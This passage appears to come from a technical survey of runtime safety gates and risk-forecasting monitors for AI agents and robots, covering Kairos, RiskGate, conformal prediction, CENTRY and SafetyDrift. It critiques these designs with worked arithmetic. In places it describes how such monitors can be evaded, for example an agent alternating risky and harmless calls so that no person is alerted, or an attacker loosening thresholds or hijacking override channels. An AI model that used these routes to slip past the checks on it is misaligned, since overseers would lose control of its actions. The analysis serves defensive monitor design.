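AnankeLabs stresses that the simulation is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same decision. This makes decisions reproducible and easier to audit, but the simulation could still make the same error every time. The terms of use in AnankeLabs' *Field Notes* describe simulation outputs as "analytical tools, not predictions" and advise against using them as the sole basis for safety-critical decisions. That advice is hard to reconcile with a rejection that nobody can appeal.

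The reply also fails when the simulation omits a remedy the operator has. For example, a database with an off-site backup is recoverable even if the simulation's only actions are left, stay and right.

Even a perfect simulation wouldn't fully justify the ban. If every future ends in loss, blocking the action also ends in loss, so the best option is the one with the smallest loss. An aircraft that is certain to leave the runway should still brake so that it leaves more slowly, but a gate that refused every command would block the brakes too. Likewise, an operator might want a compromised agent to revoke its own passwords before it goes down.

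A better argument for banning overrides doesn't depend on the simulation. Marín and Chaudhary point out that an attacker who gains control of an override channel can loosen the defences while they still appear to be on. Tired or hurried operators may also approve things they shouldn't. But these worries apply just as much to the state and action gates, where AnankeLabs considers signed, single-use tokens good enough, so they don't justify banning overrides only at the hazard gate. A less rigid rule might keep the ban for ordinary work, exempt a short list of damage-limiting actions agreed in advance, and require two people to sign off on an override if they think the simulation is wrong.

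The ban may also be less strict than it looks. According to AnankeLabs' *Deployment Overview*, the company signs a base policy, and operators can tighten its limits but not loosen them. Operators can also choose among the modes the base policy permits. If it permits observe mode, an operator could presumably restart the software in that mode, and the hazard gate would then block nothing.

### Choosing a response

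The same forecast can lead to anything from a message on a screen to a shutdown. The mildest response is to advise, which does little harm when the forecast is wrong but has no effect unless somebody acts on the advice. The older F-16 system had this weakness because it only warned the pilot.

Asking a human goes further, because the action waits for an answer. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends asking a human about ambiguous cases, questions of authorisation and high-stakes choices that leave enough time. The person needs to know the current state, the hazard, the available actions and how much time is left. The gate also needs a default for when nobody answers. In Kairos, an unanswered request expires and the rejection stands, which is sensible for a payment, but defaulting to "no" would be dangerous for a robot asking whether to keep holding a heavy load.

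A gate can also block the action and request a revision. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, a guardrail model receives the user's instruction, the current screen state and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it returns a short written reason, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. This suits software because the situation usually doesn't change while the agent revises its action, whereas an aircraft drifting off the centreline would keep moving during the delay.

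*LEASH* checks a robot's actions at two points. An action gate checks each skill before it starts, and a commit gate checks irreversible operations in the middle of a long skill. The second check is needed because releasing an object may have been safe when the robot began to move but unsafe by the time it opens its gripper. Neither gate can end the task. The operation stays blocked, and the planner must find a safer action or abandon the task.

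An agent that keeps proposing the same thing needs a limit on retries. Kairos can give each task a budget of attempts, which near-duplicate proposals use up faster, and it refers the task to a person when the budget runs out. In the sandbox test, the budget allowed three consecutive rejections, and only 9 of the 20 runs meant to reach a person did so. In seven of the others the agent switched to reading a file at some point, and in four it gave up. AnankeLabs counts all of these as correct behaviour because every risky call was blocked. Still, an agent could keep probing the gate by alternating risky attempts with harmless ones, and no person would be alerted unless another trigger applied, such as the limit on how long a task may stay open.

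For robots, a gate can correct an action instead of sending it back. The action gate in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* adjusts motor commands to keep movement within safe limits, and no plan can bypass it. A separate decision gate screens plans beforehand and can ask the user or have the robot replan. Without the decision gate, the action gate would keep correcting the movements of a plan that was bad from the start.

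Restricting permissions leaves the system running with less freedom, for example at a lower speed or with one skill disabled. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that this reduced mode needs its own stated limits, since a robot that has lost a sensor differs from the intact robot in more than speed.

Stopping is the most drastic response, and it is least disruptive before a task has begun. In *LEASH*, only the gate that screens the instruction before planning starts can end a task. Once a task is under way, the safest available end state may involve setting down a load, retreating, or holding still while supporting the load.

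Gates commonly choose among these responses based on the remaining margin. When Kairos rejects an action and a warning is active, it recommends a revision if gamma is between 0.1 and 0.5 above the floor, and human review if gamma is closer to the floor than that. This works for software because the rejected action stays blocked during the review. On a fast-moving robot, the same rule would assign human review, the slowest response, to the most urgent cases.

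### RiskGate's tighten-only rule

RiskGate, the framework that Marín and Chaudhary propose, mainly adjusts how strict the system is. Its controller, the Autopilot, manages four thresholds. Two limit how far the agent's recent transactions and tool calls may drift from their normal pattern, one limits unequal treatment of customer groups, and one limits instability in the part of the system that learns thresholds. The settings it may choose are

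$$R_A = \{u' : u' \le u_{\text{current}}\} \cup \{\text{STOP}\},$$

where $u_{\text{current}}$ is the list of thresholds now in force and $u'$ a possible replacement. Lower thresholds are stricter, so the Autopilot can leave them alone, lower them or shut the agent down, but it can never raise them. It tightens when the health index falls below 0.3, when the index is forecast to reach zero too soon, or when the system has already crossed a limit. If it needs to tighten at the edge of the safe region but has reached the lowest permitted setting, it stops the agent.

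The rule resists manipulation because of how RiskGate measures its margin. For drift, the margin is

$$d = \frac{\tau - D}{\tau},$$

where $D$ is the measured drift and $\tau$ the threshold. Suppose $D$ is 0.080 bits (a unit for the difference between two probability distributions) and $\tau$ is 0.085. Only 6% of the margin is left. If an attacker can trick the controller into raising $\tau$ to 0.160, the margin jumps to 50%, though the agent is behaving exactly as before. A controller that can't raise $\tau$ is immune to this trick.

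Cutting the threshold also lowers the margin, even when the agent has not changed. A healthy agent with a steady drift of 0.040 bits and the same threshold of 0.085 has a margin of 53%. A false alarm makes the Autopilot cut the threshold. If it cuts the threshold by a fifth, to 0.068, the margin falls to 41%. The forecast can treat this fall as a real decline and trigger another cut. Three more cuts of a fifth each bring the margin to 26%, 8% and then −15%. At that point, RiskGate blocks the healthy agent's ordinary behaviour as a violation.

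Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the trend can't separate real drift from the effects of the Autopilot's own tightening, and they regard the resulting pessimism as an error on the safe side. They also suggest that stricter thresholds could stop the ratchet by blocking more unusual actions, which should bring the agent's record back towards normal and reduce $D$. Nobody has tested whether this happens fast enough. The paper's list of ways agents degrade also includes a loop with the opposite effect, in which strict thresholds cause blocks, blocks count as anomalies, and anomalies reinforce the strict thresholds.

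The paper's main defence of the rule is that false alarms are easier to correct than missed hazards. A person can review a wrongly blocked payment and release it, whereas leaked data and settled fraud can't be undone. This is a good argument for payments but a weaker one for medical authorisations, which the paper also mentions, because a delay there can itself do irreversible harm. The rule may also give attackers a new way to shut the agent down, by provoking false alarms. A bank should probably still accept that risk, because people notice a halted agent sooner than a quietly loosened threshold.

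If the Autopilot tightens thresholds too far, a human normally has to loosen them. RiskGate's threshold learner can also loosen them slowly as evidence comes in, and its scoring favours looser settings because it penalises a false alarm (−2) twice as heavily as a missed anomaly (−1). "Tighten-only" therefore describes the Autopilot, not the whole system, and an attacker who could corrupt the learner's feedback might still get thresholds loosened, though slowly.

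One possible fix is to calculate the forecasting margin from the original threshold and use the tightened threshold only for blocking. In the example, the forecasting margin would then stay at 53% after the first cut, so the cut itself could not trigger another. The first cut would remain in force until a person or the learner reversed it.

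## Extending a measured trend to the time of crossing

The natural way to forecast slow drift is to extend the trend until it reaches the limit. The runway rule did this from a single reading of sideways speed, while RiskGate does it for software agents by fitting a line through many readings.

Marín and Chaudhary illustrate the appeal of extending a trend with a health score whose limit is 0. An agent at 0.6 may be stable, or its score may be falling by 0.017 a second, a rate that would bring it to the limit in about 35 seconds. A check of only the current score gives the same result in both cases.

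### The Viability Index

RiskGate's health score is called the Viability Index. It combines the margins for drift, fairness between customer groups, and stability of the threshold learner. Each margin is 1 when nothing is wrong, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. For fairness, RiskGate measures the gap between the share of requests it blocks for one group and the share it blocks for everyone else, with a limit of 0.25. The index is the weighted average of the three margins:

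$$VI = 0.5\,m_{\text{drift}} + 0.3\,m_{\text{fairness}} + 0.2\,m_{\text{stability}},$$

where RiskGate first cuts off any margin below −1 at −1. It then fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index. If the line slopes downwards, the predicted time to crossing is

$$t^* = -\frac{VI_{\text{now}}}{b},$$

where $b$ is the slope of the line, so $-b$ is the rate of decline. An index of 0.40 that falls by 0.005 per operation should reach zero in 80 operations.

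The framework has not been tested empirically, so there are no detection rates, false positive rates or comparisons with other monitors by which to judge the formula. Anyone can still check it by arithmetic on cases where the true crossing time is known.

Many agents may not run long enough to produce 50 readings, and none of Dhodapkar and Pishori's runs did. The formula suits long-running agents, such as one that handles payments all day. Even for these agents, the window may be slow to reflect drift. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which drift set in after a median of 73 interactions. When drift begins at that point, all 50 values in the window date from before it.

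### When the decline speeds up

Suppose the index follows

$$VI(t) = 0.40 - 0.01t - 0.0001t^2,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps from now. Fifty steps ago it was level at 0.65. It is now falling by 0.01 per step, and the fall is getting faster. It will reach zero in about 31 steps.

The line through the last 50 points has a slope of only −0.0051 because it averages the recent steep part with the earlier flat part. The formula gives 0.40 / 0.0051, or about 78 steps. Using the present rate of decline would reduce the forecast to 40 steps. The remaining error of 9 steps comes from future acceleration, which a straight-line forecast leaves out.

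The forecast improves as the crossing approaches, but it stays late:

| Steps from now | Index | Predicted steps left | Actual steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 78 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 41 | 21 |
| 15 | 0.23 | 28 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 18 | 11 |

Suppose an intervention takes 30 steps, so the operators set the alarm to go off when the predicted time to crossing drops below 30 steps. It goes off at step 15, when only 16 steps remain. RiskGate's plain rule checks the current state and tightens whenever the index is below 0.3. It would have fired at step 10, five steps before the forecast-based alarm, but both are too late for this intervention.

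The paper's remedy is to fit a curve as well as a line. RiskGate can fit a quadratic to the same 50 values and compute

$$\rho = \frac{\text{typical error of the quadratic}}{\text{typical error of the line}}.$$

If $\rho$ is below 0.85, the curve fits much better and the system warns that the straight-line forecast is unreliable. (The "typical error" is the root mean square of the gaps between the readings and the fit.)

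In the example the quadratic fits perfectly, so the warning appears. Real readings are noisy, which makes the bend harder to detect. Without noise, the line has a typical error of about 0.019 because of the bend. If each reading also has independent random error with a standard deviation above roughly 0.03, the two fits are about equally poor, $\rho$ rises above 0.85, and the warning usually does not appear, even though the forecast is as late as before.

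The opposite error can also occur. If an index has dropped from 0.69 to 0.40 over the same window but is now levelling off, the line predicts a crossing in about 68 steps, even though the index may never cross.

### A healthy average with a broken limit

Margins of −0.2 for drift and 0.9 for both fairness and stability give

$$0.5 \times (-0.2) + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.35.$$

The agent has already broken its drift limit, but the index is still above the 0.3 threshold for tightening. RiskGate detects the breach through a separate check on the worst of the three margins. But that check looks only at the current state, so it triggers tightening only after a limit has been broken.

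Marín and Chaudhary give their own example of how badly averaging can distort a forecast. An agent screening 500 loan applications gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group, from 12% at the start to 38% at the end, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12%. At application 300, the gap is 0.156, the fairness margin is 0.376 and the index is 0.760. The formula predicts that the agent will cross the fairness limit after another 1,219 applications, but it would actually do so after about 181 more.

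The estimate of 1,219 is worse than late, because the index can't reach zero through a fall in the fairness margin alone. The drift and stability margins hold steady at about 0.96 and 0.83, so even if the fairness margin fell to its floor of −1, the index would still be about 0.35. With these weights, no amount of unfair treatment can by itself bring the index of an otherwise healthy agent to zero.

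In the worked case, RiskGate intervenes at application 300 because the gap has exceeded a separate target the operators set. A standard statistical test would have detected the disparity 108 applications later, and the paper presents the earlier intervention as a benefit of continuous monitoring. It is a benefit, but it comes from a stricter limit on the present gap, much like moving the runway check in to 3.5 metres. The forecast doesn't affect the result here or in the paper's payments example.

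The obvious correction is to fit a separate line to each margin and use the earliest crossing. Marín and Chaudhary suggest the separate fits, which require three more predictions per reading. In the loan case, this would give the right answer of 181 because the fairness margin falls in a straight line. It would not correct for curvature or noise.

### Noise that persists

Fitting a line to noisy readings gives an uncertain slope, and the usual formula for that uncertainty assumes that each reading's error is independent of the last. Errors in agents' readings are rarely independent, because a busy afternoon or a batch of odd requests can push the index down for many readings in a row, which looks like the start of a decline.

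Suppose the index is at 0.40, the fitted slope is −0.005 per step and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.0005. Taking two standard errors either side, the index is falling by 0.004 to 0.006 per step, and the crossing is 67 to 100 steps away. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.8, the true standard error for 50 readings is about three times as large. The rate of decline could then be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.008 per step, and the crossing 50 to 200 steps away. An operator who needs 60 steps to intervene would have enough time anywhere in the first range, but might not in the second.

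RiskGate's measurements have this persistence built in because RiskGate calculates drift over moving windows of the last 300 transactions and the last 200 tool calls. If each reading adds one transaction, the first and last of the 50 fitted readings share 251 of their 300 transactions, so the 50 readings contain far less information than 50 separate measurements would.

The paper offers a slower, more careful calculation for this problem. One part is a standard error that allows for correlation between nearby readings, though with 50 readings its default setting looks only three steps back. The other part is a *block bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by reshuffling the data:

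1. Fit the line and record how far each reading lies above or below it.
2. Cut these gaps into overlapping blocks of eight consecutive readings, so that short runs of high or low readings stay together.
3. Join randomly chosen blocks into a new series of 50 gaps, add them to the line, and fit a new line to the result.
4. Calculate the crossing time from the new slope, and repeat 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the crossing times is the interval.

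This is a clear improvement on a single number, but blocks of eight can't reproduce errors that persist for hundreds of transactions, so the interval will probably still be too narrow. The procedure also discards every refit in which the index is level or rising, because those refits have no crossing time. If 200 of the 1,000 refits show no decline, the interval describes only the other 800 and doesn't reflect the doubt about whether the index is declining at all. The bootstrap can't correct for curvature either. It reshuffles the gaps around the same straight line, so in the accelerating example its interval would centre near 78 steps, not 31.

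RiskGate runs these checks only on request, and the real-time version uses the bare formula. A short enough $t^*$ makes the Autopilot tighten its thresholds, which determine what RiskGate blocks next. Errors in $t^*$ can therefore affect decisions, although Marín and Chaudhary defend using the bare formula by saying that such errors never do.

### Is a late forecast conservative?

The paper repeatedly describes $t^*$ as "conservative", arguing that the index can't reach zero while all three margins are positive, so at least one limit must break before or when it does. An accurate forecast for the index is therefore an upper bound on the exit time. Marín and Chaudhary call this "a deliberate feature, not a defect".

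The inequality is correct, but "conservative" is the wrong word for a forecast that overestimates the time left. If the true time left is 181 operations and the forecast is 1,219, an operator who trusts the forecast will underestimate the risk and wait too long. A conservative estimate would err on the short side. The paper uses the word in this sense elsewhere, where it prefers overestimating hidden risk and accepting some false alarms.

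Marín and Chaudhary can reply that $t^*$ is meant to forecast failure of the whole system, while RiskGate monitors each limit separately and labels a margin "boundary" when it gets close to zero. In the loan case, the fairness margin would enter the boundary zone at about application 457, 24 applications before the system breaches the limit at 481. The three index-related triggers listed for the Autopilot don't include entering this zone, so it is unclear what action the label would trigger. And if separate checks on each limit provide the protection, there's little reason to give the combined forecast its own trigger.

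To err on the safe side, the monitor could sound the alarm when the lower end of the interval for the crossing time drops below the reaction time. For the noisy index above, this means comparing the reaction time with 50 steps instead of the central estimate of 80. This rule causes more false alarms, and the alarm can still come too late if the interval is too narrow.

### Forecasting a distribution

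Sharifi and colleagues' 2024 monitor for the taxiing aircraft predicts a probability distribution for the safety metric at each of the next few seconds. To be cautious, it bases its alarm on the pessimistic end of that distribution.

A *quantile* of a forecast is the value that the metric has a given probability of falling below. If the 0.995 quantile is −0.4, the forecast gives a 99.5% chance that the metric will be below −0.4, meaning that the aircraft will be at least 0.4 metres inside its limit. The monitor takes the chosen quantile for every second up to the forecast horizon and warns if any is zero or more. It therefore warns when the predicted chance of a violation in any one second reaches 50% if it uses the median (the 0.5 quantile), or 0.5% if it uses the 0.995 quantile.

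The team trained the forecasters on 1,996 simulated taxiing scenarios, which varied the time of day, the cloud cover, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. Each run lasted about 200 seconds. A second study used existing data from a simulated car that had to stay within 5 metres of the centre of its track in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. The data contained only 175 episodes, averaging 17.5 seconds. In both studies the main tests used a 3-second horizon, which the team assumed was the minimum time a person needs to take over.

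They compared four neural networks. DeepAR predicts one second, feeds the result back in, and predicts the next, so its errors can build up. The other three, MQCNN, Seq2Seq and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), predict all the seconds at once. They also receive the outputs of the component being monitored, which DeepAR can't use. TFT gave the best overall balance of missed violations and false warnings at the pessimistic quantiles in both studies. Its results were:

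| Limit | Quantile used | Warnings that were correct | Violations predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: distance from centreline | Median | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| Aircraft: distance from centreline | 0.995 | 92.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Aircraft: heading | Median | 80.4% | 61.8% |
| Aircraft: heading | 0.995 | 30.8% | 93.2% |
| Car: distance from centre | Median | 88.0% | 62.7% |
| Car: distance from centre | 0.995 | 60.5% | 98.5% |

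Using the pessimistic tail helps to catch more violations. For the aircraft's heading, it cut the share missed from 38% to 7%, but about seven in ten warnings were false. The other three models predicted only 56% to 75% of heading violations, even at the 0.995 quantile.

The almost perfect distance results for the aircraft are probably weak evidence that the method can predict a *new* violation. The study scored overlapping 3-second windows and counted a violation in any window that contained one, even if the aircraft was already over the limit when the window began. The published error counts imply about 48,600 windows with a violation, or about 47 for each scenario that had one, although the test portion of a run lasted only about 40 seconds on average. The aircraft must have been over the limit for almost all of those test portions, which fits its tendency to follow an imaginary centreline.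 It is easy to predict that such an aircraft will still be off the centreline 3 seconds later.

Heading violations were much briefer, at about five windows per affected scenario, so the heading rows better show whether the method can predict a violation before it starts. The scores also don't measure lead time, because a warning counts as correct whether the violation is 3 seconds away or 1.

There are two more reasons for caution. The team trained the models on the earlier part of each run and tested them on the last fifth, so the models had already learned from the runs they were tested on. The study also compared neural networks only with one another, not with a simple rule such as assuming that the present rate of change will continue. That comparison would have shown how much of the accuracy came from learning.

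Sharifi and colleagues then extended the taxiing horizon from 3 to 12 seconds. For the distance limit, every model predicted a smaller share of the violations at the longer horizon, and DeepAR overtook TFT. The best overall score at 12 seconds was below TFT's best at 3 seconds. Giving the models longer histories did little to offset the longer horizon. With those histories, DeepAR also slowed to about 10 milliseconds or more per forecast, while the other three models stayed at about 2. An aircraft's controller may issue a new command every 10 milliseconds or so, which makes a slower monitor hard to use.

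Later studies haven't settled how much learning a forecaster needs. *EvoEye*'s learned monitor beat a simple formula, but a linear predictor was enough to help in the flight-test study by Feldman and colleagues. That study also set its alarm threshold using a method with a mathematical guarantee.

### Conformal prediction

A neural network's predicted 0.995 quantile does not guarantee that the real distance will stay below it 99.5% of the time. *Conformal prediction* corrects forecasts using the forecaster's past errors, and it works with any forecaster, including a straight line.

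Suppose engineers have 99 taxiing runs that they didn't use to build the forecaster. They pick one random moment in each run, forecast the safety metric 3 seconds ahead, and record the error

$$s_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i,$$

where $y_i$ is what happened in run $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast. A positive error means that the aircraft ended up closer to its limit, or further beyond it, than predicted. The engineers sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest. Say it is 0.8 metres. From then on they add 0.8 to every forecast. A forecast of −1.2 becomes −0.4 and raises no alarm, while a forecast of −0.5 becomes +0.3 and does.

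If a new run comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The error therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, so the corrected forecast will be at or above the true value with a probability of at least 95%. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the forecaster is bad, although a bad forecaster gets such a large correction that its alarm goes off constantly.

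In general, with $n$ past errors and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the correction is the error at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. For $\alpha = 0.05$ the method needs at least 19 past runs. To cover a whole run instead of one random moment, the engineers can record the largest error in each run and use those instead.

The same method could make RiskGate's forecast err on the early side. Suppose that in the required share of past runs that ended in a crossing, the formula overestimated the time left by no more than 50 steps. The monitor would then subtract 50 from each new forecast. In the accelerating example, the forecast would drop from 78 steps to 28, slightly earlier than the true crossing at 31. Such runs are hard to collect, though, because once a gate intervenes, nobody learns when the crossing would have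 happened.

The guarantee is an average over all runs. If only 2% of runs contain a violation, a forecast could fail on every one of them and still be right 95% of the time. Feldman and colleagues avoided this by setting their thresholds from unsafe flights only, so that the guarantee limited the share of violations missed.

Average coverage can also hide low coverage in particular conditions. If a tenth of taxiing runs take place on cloudy afternoons, coverage of 59% on those runs and 99% on the rest still averages 95%. Lower coverage on cloudy afternoons is plausible, since Sharifi and colleagues found that their best forecaster was least accurate on afternoons with moderate or heavy cloud.

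The most serious weakness is the assumption that the new run resembles the old ones. The runs must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order, new run included, does not change the probabilities. A new season, an updated model, a new tool or an attacker who has studied the monitor can break this assumption. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and their spread doubles, a correction that used to give 95% coverage gives about 79%. The monitor will show no sign of the drop until it starts missing violations.

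The guarantee is weakest when an agent stops behaving as it did before, which is the change that a system such as RiskGate is meant to notice. Adaptive versions of the method widen the correction after each miss and narrow it after each success, which can restore the guarantee on average over a long period. But they widen it only after a miss, so they suit small, frequent errors better than rare, severe ones such as a deleted database.

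### CENTRY and risk budgets

A newer proposal forecasts the chance of exceeding a limit without fitting a line to a score. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) describe a monitor that divides an AI system's risk among its data, hardware and model, and sets a maximum, or "budget", for each. Most of the recent monitors they review detect that risk has already passed a threshold. CENTRY also estimates, for each of the next $T$ steps, how likely each part's risk is to exceed its budget.

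It can't observe these risks directly, so it keeps a running estimate of a hidden state for each part, based on the AI system's inputs and outputs. A learned model of how these states change then simulates possible futures, including the intervention under consideration, such as removing a dataset, cutting computing time or requiring human approval. RiskGate's line can't account for interventions, so it confuses the effects of tightening with real drift. Separate budgets also avoid the averaging error. Banerjee and Raju point out that a total within budget can conceal an excess in one part.

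CENTRY guarantees that the chance of any violation over the whole horizon stays within a permitted limit, $\delta$. The designers divide $\delta$ among the three parts and $T$ steps, and CENTRY may use only interventions that keep every estimated probability of a violation below its share, minus an allowance for estimation error. The guarantee holds because the chance of at least one violation can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

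The mathematics is sound, but it requires very accurate probabilities. With $\delta$ at 5%, a horizon of ten steps and an equal division, each share is 0.05 / 30, or about 0.17%. An estimate therefore must not understate the true probability by more than 0.17 percentage points, and an error that large would use up the entire share. To establish with 95% confidence that an event has a probability below 0.17%, testers need about 1,800 independent trials in which it never occurs. They would need that many for each kind of situation the system might face, because the guarantee has to hold given whatever has happened so far.

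Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that such calibration has to be established for each deployment. This is especially hard for the hidden risks, because no instrument measures the "true" risk that a dataset contributed on a given day. Engineers can compare a taxiing forecast with the aircraft's measured distance from the centreline after the run, but someone would have to define a dataset's risk in terms of observable harm before anyone could count how often that risk exceeded its budget.

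## Estimating the chance of a violation from past runs

A monitor has to use earlier runs to predict leaks that build up through a series of ordinary steps, because extending a trend doesn't work for them. If 100 earlier agents reached the same position and 45 of them broke a rule within the next five steps, 45% is a reasonable estimate of the risk for the next agent that reaches it. In practice no two runs reach exactly the same position, so engineers sort positions into a few classes and treat every position in a class as equivalent.

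### Markov chains

A *Markov chain* is a model of a system that moves between a fixed set of states, where the probability of each move depends only on the present state. To build one from past runs, an engineer counts how often one state followed another. In Wang and colleagues' example of the household robot, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 recorded steps, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases. The estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or about 17%.

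The risk over several steps follows from these one-step probabilities. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ in one step, and $v_h(i)$ the probability of reaching a violation within $h$ steps from state $i$. Then

$$v_h(i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_{h-1}(j),$$

where $v_0$ is 1 for the violation state and 0 for all others. The chance of a violation within five steps is therefore the chance within four steps, averaged over all the states the system might be in after its next move.

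### SafetyDrift's states and transition table

SafetyDrift, the monitor that Dhodapkar and Pishori published in March 2026, applies this method to software agents. They wrote 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories: data handling, system administration, research and communication, and code debugging. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet attempted each task five to ten times in a simulated environment, for a total of 357 runs.

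The monitor describes an agent's situation by three facts:

- *Data exposure* is the most sensitive data the agent has read so far: none, public, internal, sensitive, or credentials such as passwords.
- *Tool escalation* is the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far: reading, writing files, running code, or using the network.
- *Reversibility* is whether its latest action can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

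These give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, which twelve rules sort into five risk levels: SAFE, MILD, ELEVATED, CRITICAL and VIOLATED. For example, the agent that summarises customer feedback is at SAFE while it searches an internal database. If the monitor classes customers' emails as sensitive, reading them moves the agent to MILD, and saving them to a working file leaves it there. Sending the summary by external email takes it straight to VIOLATED, because it has read sensitive data, used the network and done something it can't undo.

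Dhodapkar and Pishori set aside 72 runs for testing and counted 2,375 moves in the other 285. Their transition table, with rounded figures, is:

| Present level | To SAFE | To MILD | To ELEVATED | To CRITICAL | To VIOLATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| MILD | – | 74% | 13% | under 0.5% | 13% |
| ELEVATED | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| CRITICAL | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
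| VIOLATED | – | – | – | – | 100% |

An agent at MILD can reach a violation within two steps in three ways. It can jump there at once (0.13), stay at MILD and then jump (0.74 × 0.13), or move to ELEVATED and jump from there (0.13 × 0.07). These probabilities add up to 23.5%. The same calculation gives 32.2% within three steps, 39.3% within four and 45.4% within five. Dhodapkar and Pishori report 46.3% for five steps, and the difference is probably due to rounding in the table.

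The estimate also has some sampling error. The 95% interval for the chance of a direct jump from MILD is 11% to 16%. The five-step risk is 41% at the low end of that interval and 52% at the high end, with the chance of staying at MILD adjusted to match.

### Why the chain makes a violation certain

Only 186 of Dhodapkar and Pishori's 357 runs contained a violation, but they report a probability of 1, from every level, that every agent left unsupervised will eventually violate safety.

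The certainty comes from how the states are defined. Data exposure and tool escalation record the highest value so far, so they can never fall. VIOLATED is the only level an agent can't leave, and an agent can reach it from every other level. Any chain like this ends in a violation if it runs long enough.

The chain has no state for finishing the task, and adding one changes the answer. Suppose that an agent at CRITICAL has a 7% chance of a violation at each step and a 14% chance of finishing safely. It then ends in a violation with a probability of 7/(7 + 14), or one third. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes chains of this kind, in which success and failure are both final. In the simplest case, with one working state, the chance of success within $d$ steps is

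$$R(d) = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \varepsilon}\left(1 - (1 - \mu - \varepsilon)^d\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the chance of success at each step and $\varepsilon$ the chance of failure. However long the agent runs, its chance of failure never exceeds $\varepsilon/(\mu + \varepsilon)$.

Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, and they recommend using the risk over a limited number of steps. The lack of a state for finished runs affects those figures too. An agent that is about to finish can't commit a violation five steps from now, but the chain models it as continuing. Runs average 8.3 steps, so a five-step forecast will often extend past the end of the run.

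### How much the task category explains

In the pooled table, MILD is riskier than CRITICAL, whose five-step risk is only 29.5%. This happens because the table mixes different categories of work. Communication runs, all of which ended in a violation, often passed through MILD, while agents reached CRITICAL in every category. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain for each category.

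| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from MILD, 97% from ELEVATED |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Under 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Under 5% from any level |

The paper calls a level a point of no return if its five-step risk exceeds 85%. Only communication tasks reached that threshold, and only at MILD and ELEVATED. But every communication run ended in a violation, so a run still at SAFE was going to have one too. Reaching MILD changed only how soon it happened.

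The category-specific monitor did far better than the alternatives on the 72 test runs:

| Monitor | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule that flags risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each action alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model that also sees the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The method's warnings came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. It is also very fast because each check is a table lookup, while the language models took about 0.6 seconds per step.

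A much simpler rule, flagging every communication and data-handling run and no others, would have matched SafetyDrift's detection rate of 94.7% and false-alarm rate of 11.8%. Dhodapkar and Pishori split the runs so that the test set had the same mix of categories and outcomes as the rest. The test set, a fifth of the data, should therefore contain 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. Flagging those 40 runs would catch 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe runs.

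Because of this match, the published rates give no evidence that watching an agent's steps adds anything to knowing its type of task, although SafetyDrift may not have flagged the same 40 runs. SafetyDrift does have one practical advantage over the simple rule, because it normally waits until the agent reaches MILD, so the agent can do some of its work before anyone interrupts it. Testing whether the chain can separate dangerous runs from safe ones would require a task category with plenty of both. Data handling comes closest, but the test set probably has only four safe runs in that category.

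Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with a monitor for failing coding agents in *Automata from Agent Traces*. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% failed, but 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have been almost as precise. They report this comparison themselves.

SafetyDrift's test runs probably also came from tasks in the chain's training data, because Dhodapkar and Pishori split the data by run and each task had about nine runs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the chain would predict violations on new tasks. Results from another model, Claude Haiku, were consistent with the category figures. In 19 runs on a subset of the same tasks, communication tasks again always ended in a violation, and the violation rate for data handling was 60% for both models.

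### Violations that ignore what an email says

SafetyDrift's labels depend on which tools an agent used and which files it read. Fixed rules produced 85% of the labels and Claude Haiku produced the rest. If an agent reads sensitive data and then sends an external email, the label is VIOLATED even if the agent removed everything sensitive from the message first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. This could help explain why that rate was 100%, since an agent that has to read a client's file and then write to the client can't avoid the label.

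The rules can also register a violation when the agent has sent nothing. An agent that has read a sensitive file and separately looked something up online is at CRITICAL. If it then deletes a scratch file and the classifier labels the deletion irreversible, the agent moves to VIOLATED.

These labels make the comparison with the language models unfair. A model that read a properly cleaned email and correctly approved it would be scored as missing a violation, while SafetyDrift uses the same rules that produced most of the labels. The models also had to judge whether the current action was a violation, without knowing the task category's record, whereas SafetyDrift had to predict a future violation. The keyword rule lost points because it often reacted only when the agent called the dangerous tool, but a gate that inspects actions before they run could still stop the email at that point.

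### ProbGuard's yes-or-no conditions

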